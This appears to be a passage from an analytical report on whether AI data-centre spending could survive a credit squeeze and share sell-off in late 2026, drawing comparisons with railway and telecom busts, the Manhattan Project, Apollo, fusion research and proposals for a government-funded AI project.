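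Costlier credit does far more damage to neoclouds, specialised companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing power. Suppose a neocloud spends $10 billion on a data centre and borrows $8 billion of it. Rent brings in $3 billion a year after running costs, and the equipment loses $2 billion a year in value. At an interest rate of 9 percent, the neocloud makes a profit of $280 million a year. At 18 percent it loses $440 million a year, so it would not build the data centre.

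CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). The yield on its existing bonds shows roughly what new loans would cost, though a higher yield doesn't change the interest it pays on those bonds. If neoclouds such as CoreWeave stop building, labs and hyperscalers have less computing power to rent. Microsoft already depends on them. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast because outside providers delivered capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

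Some hyperscaler projects also rely on outside money that doesn't appear in capex. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns only 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors must therefore provide about $33 billion.

Suppliers invest in their own customers too. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had already announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, another large user of its chips. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* (2026) describes similar ties among OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and reports that defenders see them as legitimate support for a customer the supplier believes in. The arrangement makes booms and slumps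 larger. If chip sales fall, Nvidia has less money to invest in labs, and the labs can then buy fewer chips.

AI labs promise to buy compute years in advance. OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In April, City AM put OpenAI's signed deals at more than $1.15 trillion, but its projected spending on compute through 2030 at $600 billion. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, $750 billion is about $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's current run rate.

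Investors have to supply much of the difference, and a lower valuation makes their money more expensive. Buyers of $50 billion in new shares get about 4 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion, but about 12 percent of one worth $400 billion.

A lab that runs short of money would probably cut research first. Suppose it spends $40 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research on new models, and has to cut the total by 20 percent. Serving fewer customers would reduce revenue, so the lab takes the whole $8 billion from research, which shrinks by 40 percent. Long contracts delay these research cuts, because a lab that has to pay for chips anyway may as well train models on them. A lab with such contracts would first sign fewer new ones, which would reduce the compute available for models two or three years away.

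Trouble at the labs would also hurt the hyperscalers. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* puts Microsoft's third-quarter revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was about $10 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. If both figures are right, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft roughly equalled its revenue, and investors in effect paid for everything else it did. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of the profits that fund its data centres.

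### Why shares can crash when the technology succeeds

A crash in AI shares would not mean that AI had failed. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have shown how the shares of companies with a successful new technology can soar and then collapse even if investors are rational.

Part of the explanation is that uncertainty about growth raises share prices, as they argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). If a share will pay a dividend of $D$ next year, dividends grow at a rate $g$ forever and shareholders demand a return of $r$, the share is worth

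$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

With a dividend of $1 and a required return of 10 percent, the share is worth $12.50 if growth is 2 percent, $20 if it is 5 percent and $50 if it is 8 percent. An investor who thinks all three equally likely would pay the average, $27.50. If growth then turns out to be 5 percent, which is what the investor expected on average, the price falls by 27 percent.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds that the kind of risk changes as a new technology spreads. At first, people use the technology on a small scale. If it disappoints, a few companies lose money, but most people's incomes are unaffected, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. As the technology proves itself, the whole economy adopts it. A disappointment would then reduce wages, profits and share prices together, so shareholders demand a higher return for a risk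 they can't avoid.

Suppose a company will earn 10 billion dollars a year forever if everyone adopts its technology, and nothing otherwise. The table shows how its value changes as adoption becomes more likely, using illustrative returns.

| Chance of wide adoption | Required return | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 20 billion dollars |
| 60 percent | 5 percent | 120 billion dollars |
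| 90 percent | 10 percent | 90 billion dollars |

Between the last two rows, expected profit rises by half, but the company loses a quarter of its value. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their predictions in the shares of American railroads before the Civil War and of internet companies from 1992 to 2005. But they explain booms and crashes only for technologies that the economy eventually adopted, so the pattern is visible only in hindsight. Their model also leaves out the loans and bankruptcies that turn a fall in share prices into cancelled projects.

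Some price movements in November 2026 resemble this pattern. The server maker HPE raised its revenue forecast and its shares fell 16.3 percent in a day, as Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports. Either a higher required return or a belief that strong sales will end in 2028 would explain the fall, and we can't tell which from the share price alone.

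### Railways and telecoms

In the 1840s, British investors put money into railways on a scale that AI investment has not reached. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, but by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their value. In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets*, Andrew Odlyzko (2010) argues that investors were irrational and ignored reliable figures showing that there would be too little traffic to earn the profits they expected.

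British railway construction kept growing after the crash and peaked in 1847, about two years after share prices did. Buyers of new railway shares typically paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. They still owed the money when prices fell, and many sold other assets to pay it. Some planned lines were never built, but Britain got thousands of miles of track.

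In the late 1990s, American telecom companies relied mostly on money they had yet to raise to build fibre-optic networks. Their share prices and investment peaked in 2000, and investment fell by roughly half within three years. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent money to their customers, so they lost both the sales and the loans. Most of the new fibre carried no traffic at first, but it later gave internet companies cheap capacity.

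| | British railways | US telecoms | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly spending as a share of GDP | About 7% | About 1.2% | 2.3% in 2026, 3.1% forecast for 2027 |
| Delay between peak share prices and peak spending | About two years | Less than a year | Not yet known |
| Who lost most | Shareholders, many of them middle-class | Shareholders, bondholders and equipment makers | Not yet known |
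| What stayed in use | Most lines, for a century or more | Fibre, for decades | Buildings and power connections, but chips only for some years |

The AI figures cover only hyperscalers' capital spending. A crash would leave less behind than earlier crashes did, because so much of the money buys equipment that ages quickly. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. UDN reports that short-lived equipment rose from half of Microsoft's capital spending to three quarters within a year.

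The histories also suggest that spending continues through a crash when someone is already bound to pay for it. The hyperscalers have made large commitments of this kind, and Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Neoclouds resemble the telecom companies because they have to keep finding new lenders.

### The sell-off of late 2026

The Nasdaq composite reached a record on 6 October, and prices began to fall soon afterwards. Debt became the first worry when remarks by CoreWeave drew attention to how much of the construction depended on borrowing while interest rates were rising. AI infrastructure shares fell sharply on 14 October. Anthropic also told prospective buyers of its shares that its revenue growth had slowed.

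Strong sales in the late-October earnings did not reassure investors. Alphabet's shares lost more than 12 percent in a day, according to LaC News24, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the Nasdaq-100 companies lost over $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of the spending plans and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

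In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters approved ballot measures and elected candidates that sought to limit data centres. Such opposition can stop even a company with plenty of cash from building. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq was down 5.2 percent by midday (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States would become harder and that every hyperscaler was considering building abroad. The analyst Dan Ives estimated that companies would abandon at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the country.

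Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, during the sell-off, and raised $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest public offering ever. Within a week the shares traded as low as $73.85, 11 percent below the offer price, according to CNA (2026). The Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20 percent below its October record that day, and an index of chip shares was 43 percent below its June high. Insurance against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave cost more than ever. Investors were reacting to higher inflation and proposed tariffs as well as to AI.

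The fall did not reduce Anthropic's budget, because the company already had the money. It would have hurt a lab that still needed to sell shares, as OpenAI did. OpenAI had delayed its own public offering, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), and it made its latest private funding round smaller and accepted a lower valuation than it had sought. That valuation was still $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in its earlier round that year.

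Prices recovered at the end of November, but the Nasdaq still lost almost 4 percent over the month, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. By 3 December, Anthropic's shares were 45 percent above their offer price. That day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The next day, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2 percent and Japan's fell 2.7 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

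### OpenAI's two revenue gaps

In late September, several news organisations put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. The December report put it at $50 billion for the end of November. The two figures were calculated differently, so the gap does not mean that the run rate fell by $20 billion.

On 8 October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was nearing $50 billion at the end of September. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* explains that some investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's broader way of counting cloud sales. That adjustment produced the $40 billion reported for August. When OpenAI later told these investors that revenue had grown by more than 70 percent, they calculated a new figure of roughly $70 billion, according to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de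 US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026). If OpenAI's own measure grew at the same rate, its August figure was about $29 billion.

The shortfall reported in December is a separate problem, of sales that OpenAI expected but didn't make. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, while its internal outlook for the quarter was roughly $62 billion, about $12 billion higher. The people who described the shortfall to the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

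Reuters could not verify the report, and revenue may soon grow again, since the two flat months followed a quarter in which it rose by about 50 percent. OpenAI also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. But it has promised to buy so much compute that it can't go many quarters without revenue growth. City AM reported in April that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues that slow revenue growth could make it hard to pay for future computing contracts. She and Sam Altman publicly denied that they disagreed about buying compute.

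### Plans for 2027

The hyperscalers' latest statements point to higher spending in 2027. In late October, Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. It lowered its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion only because of the late deliveries. UDN reports that Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, but the remarks it quotes from Alphabet's finance chief contain no figure.

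These statements came before the elections and the worst of the sell-off, so they can't show how executives responded to either. The few later signs suggest executives have kept their plans. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that on 1 December Amazon said it was seeking to borrow $13 billion through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. Nvidia's finance chief said her company's growth plans were intact.

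Analysts have become more cautious about later years. J.P. Morgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to almost $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then grow much more slowly, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* (2026). After the elections, Ives moved his forecast for the peak in capex growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. Fund managers are more pessimistic still. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of them expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

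### A repricing or the start of a bust?

In a repricing, shareholders lose money but AI companies keep building at nearly the same pace, whereas in a bust, companies cancel projects because they can't pay for them or can't find customers.

The demand figures suggest that the sell-off was a repricing. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent in the year to the third quarter. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, 73 percent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. On 1 December the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, traded at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, but was still up about 8 percent for the year. The chip shares with the largest falls had earlier made the largest gains. Dell's shares were still worth more than twice as much after the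 sell-off as in January.

Credit markets and OpenAI's sales provide the best evidence for a bust. A neocloud can hardly build profitably if it borrows at 18 percent, and the hyperscalers rely more on lenders each quarter. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if revenue doesn't justify it. Many suppliers depend on the same few customers, and Oracle and others have promised shareholders growth that includes OpenAI's promised purchases. If OpenAI had to renegotiate its contracts, those companies would still owe their debt but wouldn't receive the income they expected.

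For the hyperscalers, the evidence up to early December fits a repricing better, since they have the cash to keep spending and customers waiting. For neoclouds, a credit squeeze has already begun. It could spread if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat through 2027, because OpenAI would need investors to cover a growing bill just as they were losing confidence. But OpenAI's customers may be moving to Anthropic, in which case another lab might take over some of the computing power that OpenAI couldn't pay for.

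### Could a fall in AI spending cause the recession?

A recession can reduce AI spending, but a drop in AI spending can also slow the economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of GDP. That share overstates AI's contribution because much of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP. Without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might also have encouraged other investment.

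How much AI spending adds to economic growth depends on how fast the spending rises, not on its level. Hyperscalers plan to raise their capital spending from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to 2.3 percent in 2026. If half of the extra money goes on imports, the increase adds about 0.45 percentage points to growth. If spending then stays at 2.3 percent of GDP, it adds almost nothing beyond keeping pace with the economy. If it falls back to 1.4 percent in a single year, the drop reduces growth by about as much as the increase raised it.

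A fall in share prices would probably do more harm, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. Economists often estimate that they spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose. If households lost $10 trillion, they would cut their spending by about $300 billion, or almost 1 percent of GDP. Together with the drop in capex, this would reduce growth by about 1.4 percentage points. An economy that normally grows by 2 percent would come close to stagnation, and it could fall into recession if banks also lent less or companies laid people off.

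The Federal Reserve would normally respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, making it cheaper for AI companies to borrow. But in early December 2026, traders were almost certain that it would raise rates at its next meeting because inflation was too high. A fall in AI spending would lower demand for memory chips and electricity, and might slow inflation enough for the central bank to change course, but only after some delay. Meanwhile, advertisers and software customers would cut their budgets, and hyperscaler profits would fall while credit was still expensive.

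## What do the nuclear programmes show about funding under rivalry?

Private investors stop paying for AI when they no longer expect a profit. Governments have other reasons to pay, including fear of a rival power. The atomic bomb programmes are a good test of how much that fear matters, because several governments learned at about the same time that a bomb might be possible. Their scientists worked from much the same physics but disagreed about how long a bomb would take, and the governments spent very different amounts.

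### The forecast that brought in the money

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that fission might lead to a new kind of bomb and hinting that Germany was interested. The government set up a committee, which provided 6,000 dollars for experiments. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts all US government spending on fission from 1939 to 1941 at about 15 million dollars, an amount the army spent on the bomb every six days in 1944.

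American scientists feared a German bomb throughout this period, so fear alone can't explain the increase in funding. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the country's wartime research, doubted at first that a bomb was worth the scientists and materials it would take. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences considered whether defence uses of fission justified "larger funds". *Report of the Uranium Committee*, by its chairman, Arthur Compton, recommended an intensified effort over the next six months.

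Britain's MAUD Committee (1941) then made a much more definite forecast. It concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war", and expected the material for the first one to be ready by the end of 1943. Bush received a draft in July. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the report carried weight because it contained actual plans by scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt trusted. By 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee was telling the government that fission weapons might dominate warfare within a few years.

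Bush reorganised the research in the autumn of 1941, before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942, after the attack. At the end of that year Bush and Conant asked for 400 million dollars to build the plants, and he agreed. The forecast best explains why the government began to take the bomb seriously. The war helps to explain why it then spent so much, since a country at war spends more easily.

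The British forecast was too optimistic. The committee thought a plant to separate the uranium would cost about 5 million pounds, or 20 million dollars at the time. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the cost of the American plant that used the recommended method at 512 million dollars by the end of 1945. The whole project cost 1.89 billion dollars. The committee also underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, and the first test came in July 1945, about a year and a half after it had expected the material to be ready. The Americans might have turned the idea down if the committee had forecast the cost and the date correctly.

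Very few people could have stopped the project. Bush reported directly to Roosevelt, who seems to have consulted no outside body before approving it. Wellerstein thinks that wider consultation would at least have delayed the project. Congressional leaders promised the money in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about what it was for.

### The same physics in Germany and the Soviet Union

The German army reviewed its nuclear research early in 1942 and asked whether a bomb could affect the outcome of the war. Its experts considered a bomb feasible, but the army decided it would cost too much and take too long. The army also expected to win soon. Germany kept only a small reactor programme. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), report that the physicists and the armaments minister, Albert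 Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years. Their forecast was good, since the American Manhattan Project took about three years with far more labour and steel than Germany could spare.

A bomb meant for use in a war must be ready before the war ends, and this deadline makes funding more sensitive to the expected wait than discounting does. Suppose officials think there is a 25 percent chance each year that the war will end. A bomb that takes two years then has a 56 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes four years has a 32 percent chance. If officials are confident of victory and put the yearly chance at 60 percent, those chances fall to 16 percent and less than 3 percent. Germany's optimism about the war therefore weakened the case for funding a bomb almost as much as its pessimism about the technology did.

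The Soviet Union had access to the optimistic forecast. Soviet spies probably first heard of the bomb project through British discussions of the MAUD report, according to the US Department of Energy. But the German army was advancing on Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and Stalin approved only a modest research effort in 1942. In August 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme.

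The Second World War had killed about 27 million Soviet people and wrecked much of the country's industry, and a famine followed in 1946. The Soviet government nevertheless gave the leaders of its nuclear programme what they asked for, including prisoners to build the plants, and the country tested a bomb in August 1949. Stolen American designs saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories. Reliable figures for the programme's cost as a share of GDP are scarce.

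Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work and also showed that a rival had one, so we can't use the Soviet case to separate the effect of believing the technology was near from the effect of fearing a rival. The case does show that a government can pay for a very expensive technology in a ruined economy if its leader believes the country's survival depends on it, though Stalin didn't have to persuade voters or lenders.

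Fear of a rival wasn't enough to make Britain lead the development of the atomic bomb. The MAUD Committee wanted Britain to pursue the bomb with the highest priority, but British scientists also thought the work would be very risky for a country under such strain, and the United States took the lead.

### Spending after the rival had gone

By late 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. They continued the project and began to plan the bomb's use against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

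By then, finishing the project would cost much less than starting it again. About 73 percent of the money spent by the end of 1945 went on plant and 27 percent on operations. About 80 percent of the total went on producing uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received 4 percent. AI companies also spend far more on data centres than on researchers, so they too could reach a point where they have spent most of the money and finishing seems cheap.

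By the middle of 1944, spending had reached 100 million dollars a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The uranium plants, still being built, were in trouble, and the project might still have failed to produce a weapon before the war ended. Having committed so much, the army spent more to fix the problems. The MAUD Committee had also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war with Germany ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

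Wellerstein's monthly figures show Manhattan Project spending peaking around 1944 and falling steeply after the autumn of 1945, once Japan had surrendered. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* dates the peak to 1946, which would mean that spending kept growing after both enemies had lost. But it also puts the peak at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending, which implies that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP. That was true in 1944 and 1945, but the share had dropped to about a quarter by 1946, so the earlier date is more likely.

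The Congressional Research Service compared, in 2008 dollars, the cost of the atomic bomb programme with the costs of the Apollo Moon programme and of research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme | Total cost | Years | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
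| Energy technology | 118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon, but NASA had already paid for much of the development, and the government also needed money for the war in Vietnam. NASA later cancelled three planned landings. Politicians had funded Apollo to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and they lost interest once they were confident it would.

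### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. They began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but that the weapon was too destructive to justify. President Harry Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway.

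Nobody yet had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and the one under study turned out not to work. American scientists found a better one in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. US spending on atomic energy roughly tripled between the 1950 and 1953 budget years, although the Korean War and new plants for ordinary atomic bombs account for much of the increase. Truman was right that the Soviet Union was a rival. Its scientists had been working on the hydrogen bomb since the 1940s and tested a version of it in August 1953.

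A few years later, American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, they came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviets were far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. A secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

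The United States kept building missiles anyway, and had more than a thousand by 1967. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the air force and its contractors wanted the orders. The Soviet Union built up its own force in the second half of the 1960s, so the Americans eventually faced the competitor they had imagined. Their main programme dated from before Sputnik, so they would have built some long-range missiles without the mistaken belief in a gap, but the mistake affected how many they built and how quickly.

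In both episodes, budgets followed what American leaders believed about the rival, whether or not they were right. Bad news about the rival also changed budgets much more than good news did. Officials rarely lose their jobs for spending too much on a threat that turns out to be small, but they may be blamed for a disaster if they ignore a real one.

### Fusion power without a military rival

Fusion also offers a way to generate electricity. Governments have paid for research on it since the 1950s, but progress has been slow and no power plant has resulted. The usual approach, holding a very hot gas in place with magnets, is of little use for making weapons. American spending on it rose after the oil crisis of 1973. In 1976 government planners estimated that a demonstration power plant could run as early as 1990 with the largest budget they could use well, and warned that a low, flat budget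 might never produce one.

A 1980 law called for a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century, but Congress did not provide the money. By the late 1990s the budget for magnetic fusion had fallen by about two thirds from its peak, after inflation. In 1986 the government shut down a $372 million fusion machine in California right after it was completed. The army had kept the Manhattan Project going partly because it had already paid for most of the plants, but a large past investment evidently doesn't protect a programme that nobody urgently needs.

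A distant payoff made fusion easy to postpone. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a payoff thirty years away is worth less than 6 percent of its face value today. Governments can discount the future less steeply, but the benefit would still come long after the politicians who approved the money had left office. The belief that fusion was far off also lowered budgets, which slowed progress and made fusion look even more distant.

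Fusion researchers found money more easily when their work had a military use. One approach uses lasers to crush tiny pellets of fuel, which helps scientists study nuclear weapons without exploding them. The US government built the National Ignition Facility in California for this purpose for about $3.5 billion. It opened in 2009, and in 2022 it became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than the lasers had delivered to the fuel.

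Other factors complicate the comparison. Cheaper oil in the 1980s reduced interest in every alternative, and magnetic fusion also lost support because the physics proved difficult. But energy research in general had attracted money because of an economic threat, and it too lost funding when that threat eased. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the Energy Department's research budgets shrank steadily during the 1980s as oil prices fell.

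### How AI differs

The Congressional Research Service attributes the different budgets partly to how threatened people felt, how clear the goal was, and who would use the result. The bomb and Moon landing programmes both responded to a foreign threat, had a goal that anyone could recognise once reached, and had the government as their customer. Energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce something that private buyers wanted.

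AI resembles the bomb in that there is a foreign threat, at least for officials who worry about China. In the other two respects it is closer to energy research. Governments can't agree on what would count as transformative AI, so they couldn't easily tell when they had reached it or whether a rival was close. Private customers also buy most of what the labs produce. In good times this is an advantage, because the labs earn revenue long before they reach transformative AI, whereas the Manhattan Project had nothing to sell. But it also makes AI budgets depend on shareholders and customers, who could lose interest for reasons unrelated to China.

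Wartime conditions also made the bomb seem affordable. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost up to August 1945 at 20 billion dollars in 1996 prices, about 0.6 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion spent on the whole American war effort. The B-29 bomber programme cost more. The army could also give the project priority over almost everything else. In 1943 the project took more than half of the army's construction labour and steel, by one estimate that Wellerstein cites. A peacetime government would have to explain using so much labour and material to voters, some of whom already oppose new data centres.

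AI companies are less secretive than the Manhattan Project was, because they have to show customers what their models can do. A rival government can try most of these models itself, which should make it less likely to imagine a large gap that doesn't exist. But companies may keep their best systems for internal use. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work Belfield and Ruhl discuss, points out that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on abilities that may be unachievable.

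### What governments spend now

The US government pays for a small part of American AI development. In the mid-2020s its non-defence agencies spent about 3 billion dollars a year on AI research, about as much as the hyperscalers plan to spend on capital equipment every day and a half in 2026. The Defense Department spends more than that on AI and autonomous weapons, depending on what one counts. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the Energy Department's laboratories, data and supercomputers for AI research. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission did not come with a budget of that size.

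The government helps AI companies in other ways, such as subsidies for chip factories and faster permits for power plants. Its limits on selling advanced chips to China are also a response to rivalry, but they slow a competitor and cost the Treasury very little.

China's government pays for a larger share of its country's AI investment than the American government does. In 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, or about 48 billion dollars, for its chip industry, and in early 2025 it added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach as much as 98 billion dollars that year, about 56 billion of it from the government. Such estimates are rough, because local governments and state-owned companies invest alongside private ones. The estimated total is less than a quarter of the 416 billion dollars that the four American hyperscalers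 spent in 2025.

The difference affects how stable funding is. If Chinese investors lose confidence, the state can tell its banks and companies to keep investing. In the same situation, the American government would have to find new money, borrow it or persuade Congress to approve it, and it would have much more private spending to replace.

### An AI Manhattan Project

Calls for a new Manhattan Project are common and usually come to nothing. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found that someone called for one almost every week, for causes as varied as cancer and solar power. Some calls for an AI version have come from people close to government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first its top recommendation.

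*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on security, arguing that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If espionage and sabotage are the main worry, the government could respond with guards and secrecy rules without paying for more compute.

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start to ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected them to accept the idea slowly and then suddenly, much as Roosevelt's advisers did in 1941. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that his premises are believable but don't imply that the state will take over AI research. A government can decide that a technology is vital to its security and still leave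 private companies to develop it, as it does with most weapons.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a project could achieve. They began with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, which would be about 122 billion dollars a year today, and with NASA's peak share during Apollo, which would be about 244 billion. (NASA's share was 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the figure for Apollo alone, because the agency had other programmes.)

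They then estimated how much computing the larger sum would buy over three years. They assumed that 80 percent of it went on chips, that a dollar bought 30 percent more computing power each year, and that the chips spent 100 days on a single training run at 40 percent of their full speed. This gave about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ arithmetic operations. As a check, they supposed that the government pooled the AI chips that Nvidia was on course to sell to American buyers, and got $3 \times 10^{29}$. Their final estimate was roughly $2 \times 10^{29}$ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend at the time.

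A run of that size would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply that much, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the president has legal powers to redirect supplies. They were less sure about other obstacles. Labs normally test their methods on many smaller runs before a very large one, and a government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

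The hyperscalers plan to spend 2.3 percent of US GDP in 2026, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, though some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing. A government project that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share would add 122 billion dollars, only about a sixth of what the hyperscalers already plan to spend.

Pooling the chips that companies already own would do more. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone could multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and put that project about a year ahead of the trend. The government might not need much money to do this, but it would have to take chips away from paying customers or compensate the companies that own them.

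### Would rivalry keep AI funded through a slump?

If investors lost confidence in AI, the US government might fund the labs itself rather than let them shrink while Chinese ones kept going. The nuclear programmes give this argument some support, since the Soviet Union built its bomb in terrible economic conditions. Similarly, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA start a large AI programme soon after a severe recession. A government that can borrow in its own currency is also less exposed to a market crash than an AI lab is.

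But DARPA's programme lost funding in 1986, when the Cold War was still under way and Congress wanted a smaller deficit. Rivalry may protect defence spending as a whole without protecting any one programme, because missiles and aircraft also help counter a rival. AI would have to compete with them for funding, and its supporters would find it harder to make their case just after a crash had ruined investors who had believed similar promises.

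The sums are also much larger than in any of the historical cases. If the hyperscalers halved their planned spending of about 730 billion dollars, the government would have to spend 365 billion a year to fill the gap, or a little over 1.1 percent of GDP. That is almost three times the Manhattan Project's peak share and more than a third of what the United States spends on defence. The government seems very unlikely to spend that much in peacetime.

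Saving only the most advanced research would cost far less. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly 40 billion dollars a year in the third quarter of 2026, and a programme the size of the Manhattan Project could pay for three times that much. The government could also promise to buy computing power or guarantee loans, which would cost it little at first. Government support prompted by rivalry could plausibly keep one or two leading labs working even if data centre construction as a whole slowed sharply. Start-ups with unusual ideas would gain little, since officials in a hurry would probably back the companies already ahead.

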